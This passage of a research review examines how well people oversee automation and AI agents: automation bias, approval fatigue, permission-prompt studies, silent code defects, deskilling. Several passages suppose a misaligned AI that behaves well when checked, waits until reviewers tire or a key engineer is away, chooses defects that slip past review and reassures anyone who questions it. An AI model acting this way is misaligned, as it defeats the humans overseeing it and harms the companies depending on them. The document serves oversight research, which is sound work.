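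Second, Wickens and colleagues objected to how the researchers measured awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The measure may have captured what the operators had learned about the plant over their careers more than what they knew at the moment of the fault.

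Wickens and colleagues also noted that Jamieson and Skraaning had no measure of normal performance to compare with performance during the fault, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. They thought the operators' own ratings, which showed more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, deserved more weight than they received.

In their rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion. To answer the point about numbers, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and still found no effect on response time or performance. They calculated that this larger analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of the size assumed (its statistical power). As for the operators' ratings, they argued that people may distrust a new system simply because it is new.

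The larger analysis is a good answer to the complaint about sample size but not to the one about the valve, because more data on how crews handle a broken valve would still be little evidence of how they would manage without the procedure system. The ratings are harder to dismiss than Jamieson and Skraaning suggest, because skilled operators adjust how they work to keep their results steady, and so may feel themselves losing track of events well before their performance drops.

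### What counts as a failure

Skraaning and Jamieson took up the objection about the valve in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that researchers had never properly defined "automation failure", and that an overly narrow or broad definition can limit what an experiment can explain. The article appeared in a journal with fifteen commentaries and a reply.

Their own proposal sorts failures by how they arise. In an elementary failure, part of the automation stops working, for example because it loses power. In a systemic failure, the automation may do just what its designers intended and still produce a bad result, because something it depends on has gone wrong. In a breakdown of interaction, the design leaves people unable to tell what the automation is doing, perhaps because it changed mode without making this obvious.

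The server assistant could fail in each of these ways. Its provider might have an outage. It might work perfectly but rely on an inventory that wrongly lists the old backup as a duplicate. Or it might have switched from asking before each deletion to reporting afterwards, while the engineer still believed it would ask.

On this wider view, the stuck valve does count, because the procedure system could not move on to its next step while the valve was open, and so it stopped helping the crew. Wickens and colleagues could still answer that a system that stops because of a faulty valve has not misled anyone, and that misleading people is more dangerous.

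Real accidents suggest that the wider view matters. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines jet crashed while approaching Amsterdam after a faulty altimeter reading caused the automatic throttle to reduce power as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The throttle itself was working, and the crew did not notice the loss of speed in time. Laboratory studies rarely include such failures. In one of the commentaries, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of vehicle automation and could classify 93 of the failures under Skraaning and Jamieson's scheme. Only two studies had used a systemic failure.

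The exchange did not settle whether the nuclear experiment was a fair test. Endsley, for one, again criticized its awareness measure and small number of crews, and Skraaning and Jamieson rejected both points at length. But none of the fifteen commentaries defended the usual laboratory failures as realistic. The lumberjack effect has reasonable support for students who suddenly lose a tool they rely on, but there is very little direct evidence either way for experienced staff. A company therefore shouldn't assume that seniority will enable its engineers to cope when the AI fails.

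### When the AI goes on working

In the space capsule experiment, the aid was gone in the last block and every student knew it. They had only to do the job. A misaligned AI might carry on producing tidy reports and correct answers to most questions, so people would first have to realise that there was something to take over from:

chance of recovery = chance of noticing × chance of taking over successfully once someone has noticed

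Suppose staff notice a hidden problem 20 per cent of the time, and keeping them in practice raises their chance of a successful takeover, once they notice it, from 60 to 90 per cent. Practice then raises the overall chance of recovery from 12 to 18 per cent. If an alarm made them notice every time, the same practice would raise it from 60 to 90 per cent. Most experiments on breakdowns resemble the case with the alarm.

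A few studies included automation that went wrong while appearing to work. In an experiment that Wickens describes, people steered a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts use. Some steered manually, some followed an orange line on the screen that showed the correct path, and some had an autopilot that followed the line for them. The participants practiced for hours and then completed six trials with no errors. The researchers then entered the wrong coordinates, so that the line led into a table, and disabled the warning that should have sounded when the arm came near an obstacle.

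The autopilot gave the best results in the normal trials and the worst in the failure trials. People who steered along the line themselves did better than manual operators in the normal trials, and their performance dropped only slightly when the line was wrong. Wickens classes the line as help with understanding the situation, but it is close to advice because it shows the operator where to go. The result is therefore some evidence that a person who carries out advice can catch a hidden error that a person watching an autopilot would miss.

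The result was different in the space capsule experiment, where the aid was still running but diagnosed one fault wrongly near the end of the fourth block. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, and most of them had opened the readings that contradicted it. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. The kind of aid made no significant difference. Six of the 14 students who received only a diagnosis accepted it, as did seven of those who also received recommendations and five of those who used the approval gate.

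The two results are compatible because the errors came at different points. The arm's path went visibly wrong while people were steering, so steering gave them another chance to notice the error. The capsule's diagnosis was wrong before anyone acted, and all three aids supplied it, so students who then did the repair by hand did the wrong repair.

If the engineer deletes the server logs herself, she is protected from an assistant that says it will clear the logs but would also delete the backups. Doing it herself doesn't protect her if the assistant's advice is false, so she needs another safeguard for that case.

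Wickens's second experiment suggests that an extra display may help people cope when an aid fails. In it, 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid was reliable for several blocks, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have put one aircraft in the way of another. This was decision support, since the controllers could accept or reject the advice, but their success rate still dropped sharply at this first failure. The drop was much smaller for the half who had an extra display showing the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes.

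Wickens concludes that a clear view of the underlying data can reduce the drop in performance when automation fails, without giving up the automation's benefits. He notes that the experiment didn't compare this aid with a less automated one, so it can't show whether the display works better than automating less. The engineer would need a display that gets its data directly from the storage system, not from the assistant.

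In all these experiments, the researchers decided when the machine would fail, and the machine did nothing to hide the failure or keep control. A capable misaligned AI might wait until the only engineer who understands the backups is on holiday. It might also behave well whenever someone checks, so that people come to see checking as a waste of time. The wrong coordinates and the wrong diagnosis are the closest examples in this research, but in both cases anyone who examined the available evidence properly could have found the error.

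The experiments on breakdowns apply more directly to what happens after people discover that an assistant has been working against them. A company that discovers this will have to switch its assistant off and do the work without it, much as the students in the last block had to work without their aid. But the company may have used its assistant for years, while the students had used their aid for two hours.

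## Do people stop bad proposals before they take effect?

The case for advisory AI depends on staff rejecting the assistant's bad proposals before they take effect. If they do, the company seldom needs to take over from the assistant. Since the 1990s, researchers have measured how often people catch bad proposals, first in flight simulators and more recently with radiologists and programmers, and the catch rates are often below half.

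### An adviser that is usually right

The classic experiment, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a map and some gauges. They had to press a particular button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. For half of them, the aid announced these events and recommended the response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

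Out of 100 events, the aid failed to flag six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students using the aid showed two forms of automation bias. They followed the wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake, and they missed 41 per cent of the events that the aid failed to flag. Students with no aid missed 3 per cent of those same events.

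The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. But this counts every event equally. If each mistake caused by the aid had done twice as much damage as other mistakes, the students would have been better off without it.

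This was decision support in the strict sense, because the students pressed the buttons themselves, but most of them still took the wrong action.

Skitka then tested some remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member to help watch the instruments made no difference, though the second person also had multiplication problems to do. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages or telling students that they must verify its instructions made no difference either. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to report.

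Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. Experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the computer's message alone would not justify doing so.

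Parasuraman and Manzey's review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that experts become complacent too, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate the problem. Complacency appears when other work competes for a person's attention, as it does for an engineer who has to approve commands while doing something else.

### Radiologists and wrong advice

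*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
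|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The radiologists also had all the information they needed to notice the error, because they could see the mammogram, whereas the engineer with an unlabelled backup has less information.

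The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how any real product performs. A product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time would probably not stay in use for long. A more accurate product would give fewer wrong ratings, but its users would have less reason to suspect them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar trade-off among 223 health professionals in a simulated diagnostic study. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without any. The paper also says people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

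### The 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a much larger experiment in 2026 on how people review a coding agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the experiment and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

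The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time. The automated check in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

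People refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click through prompts from the start.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation in any case. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

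### Adding a person behind the check

In this experiment, the check stopped 937 of 1,053 commands, and people stopped six that it missed. Using both reviewers would have caught 943, or 89.6 per cent, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone.

People caught six (about 5 per cent) of the 116 commands that the check missed, and about 15 per cent of the ones it blocked. They would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes were unrelated to the check's, so whatever caused the check to miss a command probably caused people to miss it too. Because six is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent, but even at 11 per cent, people would add little to the check.

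To get those six, a company would have to ask people to read every command the check allows, which in ordinary work is nearly every command.

A company could instead show people only the commands that the check blocks and let them overrule it. This would take much less of their time, but it could be dangerous. The testers approved 800 of the 937 blocked commands. If they had been able to release those 800, the combined catch rate would have been 13 per cent.

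People might be warier of a command if they knew that a check had objected to it, but the testers had no such warning. An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when a check flags suspicious actions and asks a person about them. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

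One group approved or refused all 18 actions and blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven that overreached. For another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9 per cent of the seven, so people approved almost half of the overreaching actions even after the model had referred them. The prompts described each action in the same neutral words for both groups, so people might have blocked more if the prompts had explained the model's objection.

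Some of those approvals were reasonable. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people were happy to allow. But 12 of the 34 people who reviewed every action approved the permanent deletion of the timesheet, and 12 let the assistant read private messages.

A person adds most to an automated check when she has information the check lacks. The engineer might remember that a customer's records were never copied to the new system. Anthropic's testers had no such knowledge because they were working in an unfamiliar environment.

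### How far to trust the 13.6 per cent

Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. Simon Willison, a programmer who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security in 2026 (Willison, 2026), wrote of the prompt-injection results in the same announcement that he would "like to see more independent confirmation". *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had provided some outside testing in April, when it stress-tested auto mode. Yan notes that automated permission systems can miss actions they should refer to a person when the instructions are deliberately ambiguous. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were clear cases, which should have been easy for both an automated check and a person to catch.

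The testers may have read less carefully than people whose own work is at risk, since the code wasn't theirs. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which gave them a reason to stay alert that ordinary users don't have. Anthropic's comparison of flagged real sessions, in which people were mostly doing their own work, also favours the check, but with a smaller gap in serious harm (6.3 per cent against 2.4, or less than three to one). In the experiment, people missed almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did. The real sessions weren't a fair comparison, but they are a reason not to assume that switching to the check would cut harm eightfold.

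The catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would catch 100 per cent. In Anthropic's earlier test on its staff's work, the check blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. Ordinary users refuse about 3 per cent of all prompts. If 100 out of 100,000 commands were dangerous and these rates held, the check would stop 89 dangerous commands and wrongly block about 400 harmless ones. People would stop about 14 dangerous commands and refuse roughly 3,000 harmless ones, though many of those refusals would reflect preference rather than false alarms. The calculation is rough because the rates come from different tests, but it gives no sign that the check achieved its catch rate by blocking indiscriminately.

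The experiment's biggest limitation for deciding whether to keep AI advisory is that the testers only clicked a button, so it measures an approval gate rather than decision support.

There is little evidence that people are much better at rejecting wrong advice when they carry out the action themselves. The students in the flight simulator refused only 35 per cent of wrong instructions, and the radiologists wrote down the wrong ratings themselves. Both groups did better than Anthropic's testers, but the tasks were so different that the comparison is nearly worthless. The space capsule experiment compared the two arrangements on the same task and found no significant difference in how many students accepted a wrong diagnosis. Researchers could settle the matter by giving two groups of engineers the same dangerous commands, asking one group to approve them and the other to type them in.

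### What people choose to read

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. They appear to save their attention for things they care about and can judge. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found the same split in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

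Reviewing the finished code doesn't make up for approving actions without checking them, because a command can delete a folder or leak a password without leaving any trace in the code. Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people check. Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who weren't. This may be because the heaviest users both hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

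Some people stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both).

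Public complaints can't show how common these failures are, but they do show that some prompts, such as a request to run "python3 setup.py", hide a command's effects just as "make clean" can. Even a user who read such a prompt carefully couldn't tell what would happen. The reports also suggest that catching the problem beforehand matters. Where the outcome was known, 83 per cent of users noticed the harm immediately, yet 40 per cent of the incidents caused at least some permanent loss.

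If uninformative prompts are part of the problem, more informative ones should help people catch more unsafe requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers, who each reviewed 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests were unsafe, often because of something the agent had done several steps earlier. For example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, so the request looks fine on its own.

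| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising them seemed to help further, but with 20 people per group the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people still let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

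It also took about 17 seconds longer than the short description, which adds up to nearly half an hour for someone who answers a hundred prompts a day. The volunteers answered only 12, and people who are short of time might soon stop reading the extra information. The system also has to be able to work out the consequence. Hossain and colleagues used a monitor that traces where each file came from, which would reveal the raw invoices in report.csv. Like a trial run, it would not by itself reveal that a backup was the only copy.

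### Confident and wrong

In the studies so far, reviewers had only a few seconds and a button to press. People might do much better with time to investigate. In the October study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks. Before handing in the work, they could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and change whatever they liked.

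The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic tests fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that violated one of the written requirements but passed the tests. The instructions had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that their solution met every requirement at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they missed the defect as when they fixed it, so a manager couldn't have found the bad work by asking whether they were sure.

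They weren't lazy. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

- In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the required tests.
- In 40, they checked something relevant to the requirements.
- In 35, their checks produced evidence that could have revealed the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they went on to fix the defect. They fixed two more by other routes.

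The biggest loss came between the first two steps. Many people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, and neither was likely to expose the defect. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero, but they had to think of that test themselves.

Skill helped, as it did for the radiologists. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent, though these groups are small. Feedback may also have helped. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent to 51 per cent in the second half, although practice could explain some of the increase. They targeted their checks better without checking more often.

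The effect of seeing the agent fail seemed to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only weak evidence that trust returns after one good result.

Of the defects in these experiments, the silent ones most closely resemble a proposal from a misaligned AI, because they looked like finished work and passed the available tests. But the researchers did not design them to get past a careful reader, and success ranged from 8 to 75 per cent between tasks because some defects were much easier to catch than others. A misaligned AI trying to get a defect past review would choose one that is hard to catch, and it could also reassure anyone who asked it to check the work.

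### Rare dangers are harder to catch

These studies disagree a good deal about how well people do. One likely reason is that some of them contained far more bad proposals than others:

| Task | How often the proposal was bad | Bad proposals that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's commands | Once per session | 14% |
| Flight simulator | 6 in 100 events | 35% |
| Mammograms | 12 in 40 | 20 to 46% |
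| Python tasks with silent defects | 2 in 6 | 39% |
| Simulated assistant, every action reviewed | 7 in 18 | 60% |
| Agent's requests, from the shortest to the best prompt | 1 in 2 | 45 to 76% |

The catch rate tends to rise with the share of bad proposals. The tasks differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it makes sense because someone who keeps finding problems has a reason to keep looking. A good assistant might make one dangerous proposal in a thousand, which is rarer than in most of these experiments, so the higher figures in the table probably overstate the catch rate in ordinary work. The pattern also implies that a safer assistant will tend to have less careful reviewers.

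### Attention as a limited supply

If people become inattentive after reviewing too many actions, asking them to review more could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) presents a simple model of this, using 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model gives each action a risk score, and the system sends every action above a threshold to a person and lets the rest go ahead without review.

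The simulated reviewer catches everything at first. After a certain number of reviews, C, each further one lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 per cent:

catch rate = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C), but never above 1 or below 0.2

If C is 25, the reviewer is catching half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review and only a fifth from the 65th onwards. The threshold for asking therefore has to balance the risk of letting dangerous actions go ahead without review against the risk of wearing the reviewer out before they arrive.

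| Reviews before fatigue starts (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, skipping some reviews is safer than reviewing every action. The best share of actions to review is still high, because the risk scores were poor on such difficult actions and the system couldn't safely approve many by itself. With better risk scores, it could ask people to review far fewer.

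This is a simulation, and Turan says the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. Nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The evidence in this section supports part of that assumption. Anthropic's testers did get worse with more prompts, but they started at about 17 per cent, far below 100. In Yan's experiment, cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 didn't improve the catch rate, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

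If reviewers miss most dangerous commands to begin with, a company can expect less benefit from sending them fewer commands. Suppose a screen sends people a tenth of all commands, including 70 per cent of the dangerous ones, and the lighter load lets them catch 17 per cent of the dangerous ones they see instead of 5. They would then stop about 12 per cent of all dangerous commands, compared with 5 per cent if they reviewed everything. Blocking everything the screen flags would stop 70 per cent, but the company would have to accept that a tenth of its agent's commands no longer ran, or find reviewers who could release the harmless ones without also releasing the dangerous ones.

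Tired reviewers are also easier to attack. Turan simulated someone hiding one malicious action among harmless ones, with C set at 25. When the system sent the reviewer 88 per cent of routine actions, hiding the malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40 per cent of the time. When the system sent 26 per cent, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

A misaligned agent would not need an outside attacker to arrange this, because it writes the requests and decides when to make them. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers chose when the dangerous command appeared. An agent that waited until after the fiftieth prompt would have faced reviewers who caught about one dangerous command in twenty. An adviser could likewise wait until an engineer had followed fifty good recommendations that day.

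## Does advisory use preserve the skills that oversight needs?

Skilled reviewers catch more errors, as the experienced radiologists and advanced programmers did. Supporters of advisory AI expect people to keep these skills if they keep making the decisions. Bainbridge doubted this, because following a computer's advice gives people little practice at working out answers themselves.

Researchers usually test this by taking the AI away and seeing how people manage alone, but comparing the result with how well those people did before can mislead. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a different comparison:

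effect on skill = quality of unaided decisions after using the AI − quality of unaided decisions if the person had never used it

Suppose an engineer could correctly judge 70 per cent of backups when she joined the company. After two years with an assistant she can judge 80 per cent, but without it she would have reached 90. The assistant's effect is −10 points, even though she has lost no skill. The effect would be the same if she had started at 90 and slipped to 80, when she would have stayed at 90 without the assistant, but in that case her skill would have decayed. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, uses "deskilling" only for this kind of decay. Decay is easier to detect than a failure to learn, because old assessments show that the person used to do better, and renewed practice may reverse it. A recruit who never learned the skill has no earlier record to compare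 with and has to learn it from the beginning.

### What airline pilots kept

Airliners have both systems that advise pilots and systems that act. The flight director calculates which control movements the pilot should make and displays them, while the autopilot makes the movements itself. The flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg of the route automatically. An alerting system monitors the instruments, reports faults and recommends remedies for many of them.

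In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how 16 working Boeing 747 pilots flew in a NASA simulator when cockpit automation was taken away. The pilots had flown for almost 18,000 hours on average. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off, yet their hand-flying was mostly sound. They had more trouble with the missed approach, the busy period after a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. Flying it by hand, they strayed from their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases without the flight director, compared with 2 of 32 when they followed its commands.

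The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the computer and its map display. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Four failed to descend to an altitude that they had just read aloud from the chart. Almost all of them could still operate the older radio navigation equipment, but they struggled when they had to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

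Casner and colleagues had no record of how well these pilots navigated before they used automation, and no comparison group of pilots who had never used it. They inferred the decline from the pilots' early training and lack of recent practice. A 1971 experiment makes this inference more plausible. After training, its pilots went four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills again lasted, but their ability to recall procedures and keep track of a flight deteriorated.

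The navigation errors are evidence about delegation, because the flight management computer acts by itself. The flight director is closer to advisory AI. Eleven of the pilots said they sometimes practised by flying manually with the flight director on, but Casner and colleagues think this "probably falls short" of maintaining their skill at scanning the instruments. The speed errors without the flight director fit that view, although flying without it may simply be harder. An engineer who types in the commands her assistant recommends gets similar practice, because she carries out decisions without having to make them.

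### A box around the polyp

Colonoscopy provides a test of AI that only gives advice. As a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, the AI marks possible polyps on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them. Doctors look especially for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises the results. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

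The researchers didn't assign doctors at random to work with or without the AI, so something else may have caused the fall in detection. The two groups of patients differed in sex and in how many had sedation. The difference in sex can't explain the fall, because the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have gone up. Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests seasonal variation as another possible cause. With about 34 later colonoscopies per doctor, the researchers also couldn't tell whether most of the doctors had got worse or only a few.

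Critics cited by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, also argue that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the secondary results, which showed no significant decline. One of those results weakens this objection. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which just missed statistical significance but is close to the relative fall in the main result. The number of advanced adenomas didn't change, which is better evidence against serious harm, but they were so rare that the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

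A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
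|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. But the margin of error is wide enough that the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to about 23 per cent. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

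The trial differed from the Polish study because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients when researchers measured their work on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work without AI again. Earlier research found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the AI is on. If that habit carries over to examinations without AI, doctors might miss polyps they can still recognise.

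*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital where half the endoscopy rooms had AI, and found that detection without it did not decline over three years. A published reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that in the same data, doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers in the colonoscopies without AI. It suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so the difference may have another cause. Distraction would be a problem with using the advice rather than a loss of skill, but an assistant that keeps flagging old log files could distract the engineer in the same way.

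Together, the three studies make a large, permanent loss of skill among experienced doctors unlikely. A temporary lapse of attention is still plausible, and it would matter to a company whose assistant monitors some of its servers and leaves the rest to staff.

### Fifteen minutes with fractions

Randomised experiments avoid most of the doubts about who the patients were, but their tasks are simpler and much shorter. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 people were given 15 fraction problems. Some could use GPT-5 on the first 12, and it already had the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". This group then lost access to the AI without warning for the last three.

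People who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of those three problems, compared with 74 per cent in the control group. They also skipped more of them (20 per cent, compared with 11), even though there was no penalty for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a sign that people were giving up more easily.

Part of the difference came from which participants the researchers excluded. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could meet that threshold without understanding fractions. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 with AI, so the comparison left out most of the weakest members of the control group.

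In the second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers screened everyone on three easy problems before anyone had the AI. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, with the AI group solving 71 per cent and the control group 77. That difference was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was. In the third experiment, which used reading comprehension, the AI group again did worse, answering 76 per cent correctly compared with 89 for the control group, and skipped significantly more questions.

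These results are good evidence of a small immediate loss, but probably not of forgetting, since adults don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The control group had just practiced a rusty skill on 11 problems, and many people in the AI group had skipped that practice. Some may also have lost patience once they had to work for an answer, especially as their pay didn't depend on getting it right. An engineer deciding what to do with customer records has more reason to persist.

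### Hints and answers

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used it. Those who mainly asked for answers did worst once it was gone:

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 12% | 89% | 7% |
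| Control group, no AI available | – | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been keener or better at fractions to begin with. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups on the three screening problems, but these were too easy to reveal much.

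In the table, people who had the AI but ignored it scored 12 points higher than the control group, although both groups solved every problem alone. The AI can't have caused that gap, so it probably reflects the kind of person who chooses not to use it. Some of the gap between the answers and hints groups may also reflect who chose each option.

A field experiment by Bastani and colleagues provides stronger evidence because the researchers assigned students to different kinds of help. High-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4 did better during practice, then scored 17 per cent lower on an exam taken without it, according to *The enrichment paradox* (2026). *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version restricted to guidance prevented this loss but did not raise scores above those of students who had no AI.

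Maier and colleagues then tested whether people could keep access to full answers without losing the benefit of practice. They gave 704 people fraction problems like Liu's, but their assistant offered guidance by default and a complete answer only on explicit request. In the group that had only the assistant, fewer than 40 per cent ever requested a complete answer. This group scored 62 per cent on the final test, compared with 65 per cent for people with no AI. The difference wasn't significant, but the results are also consistent with a loss like the one in Liu's second experiment.

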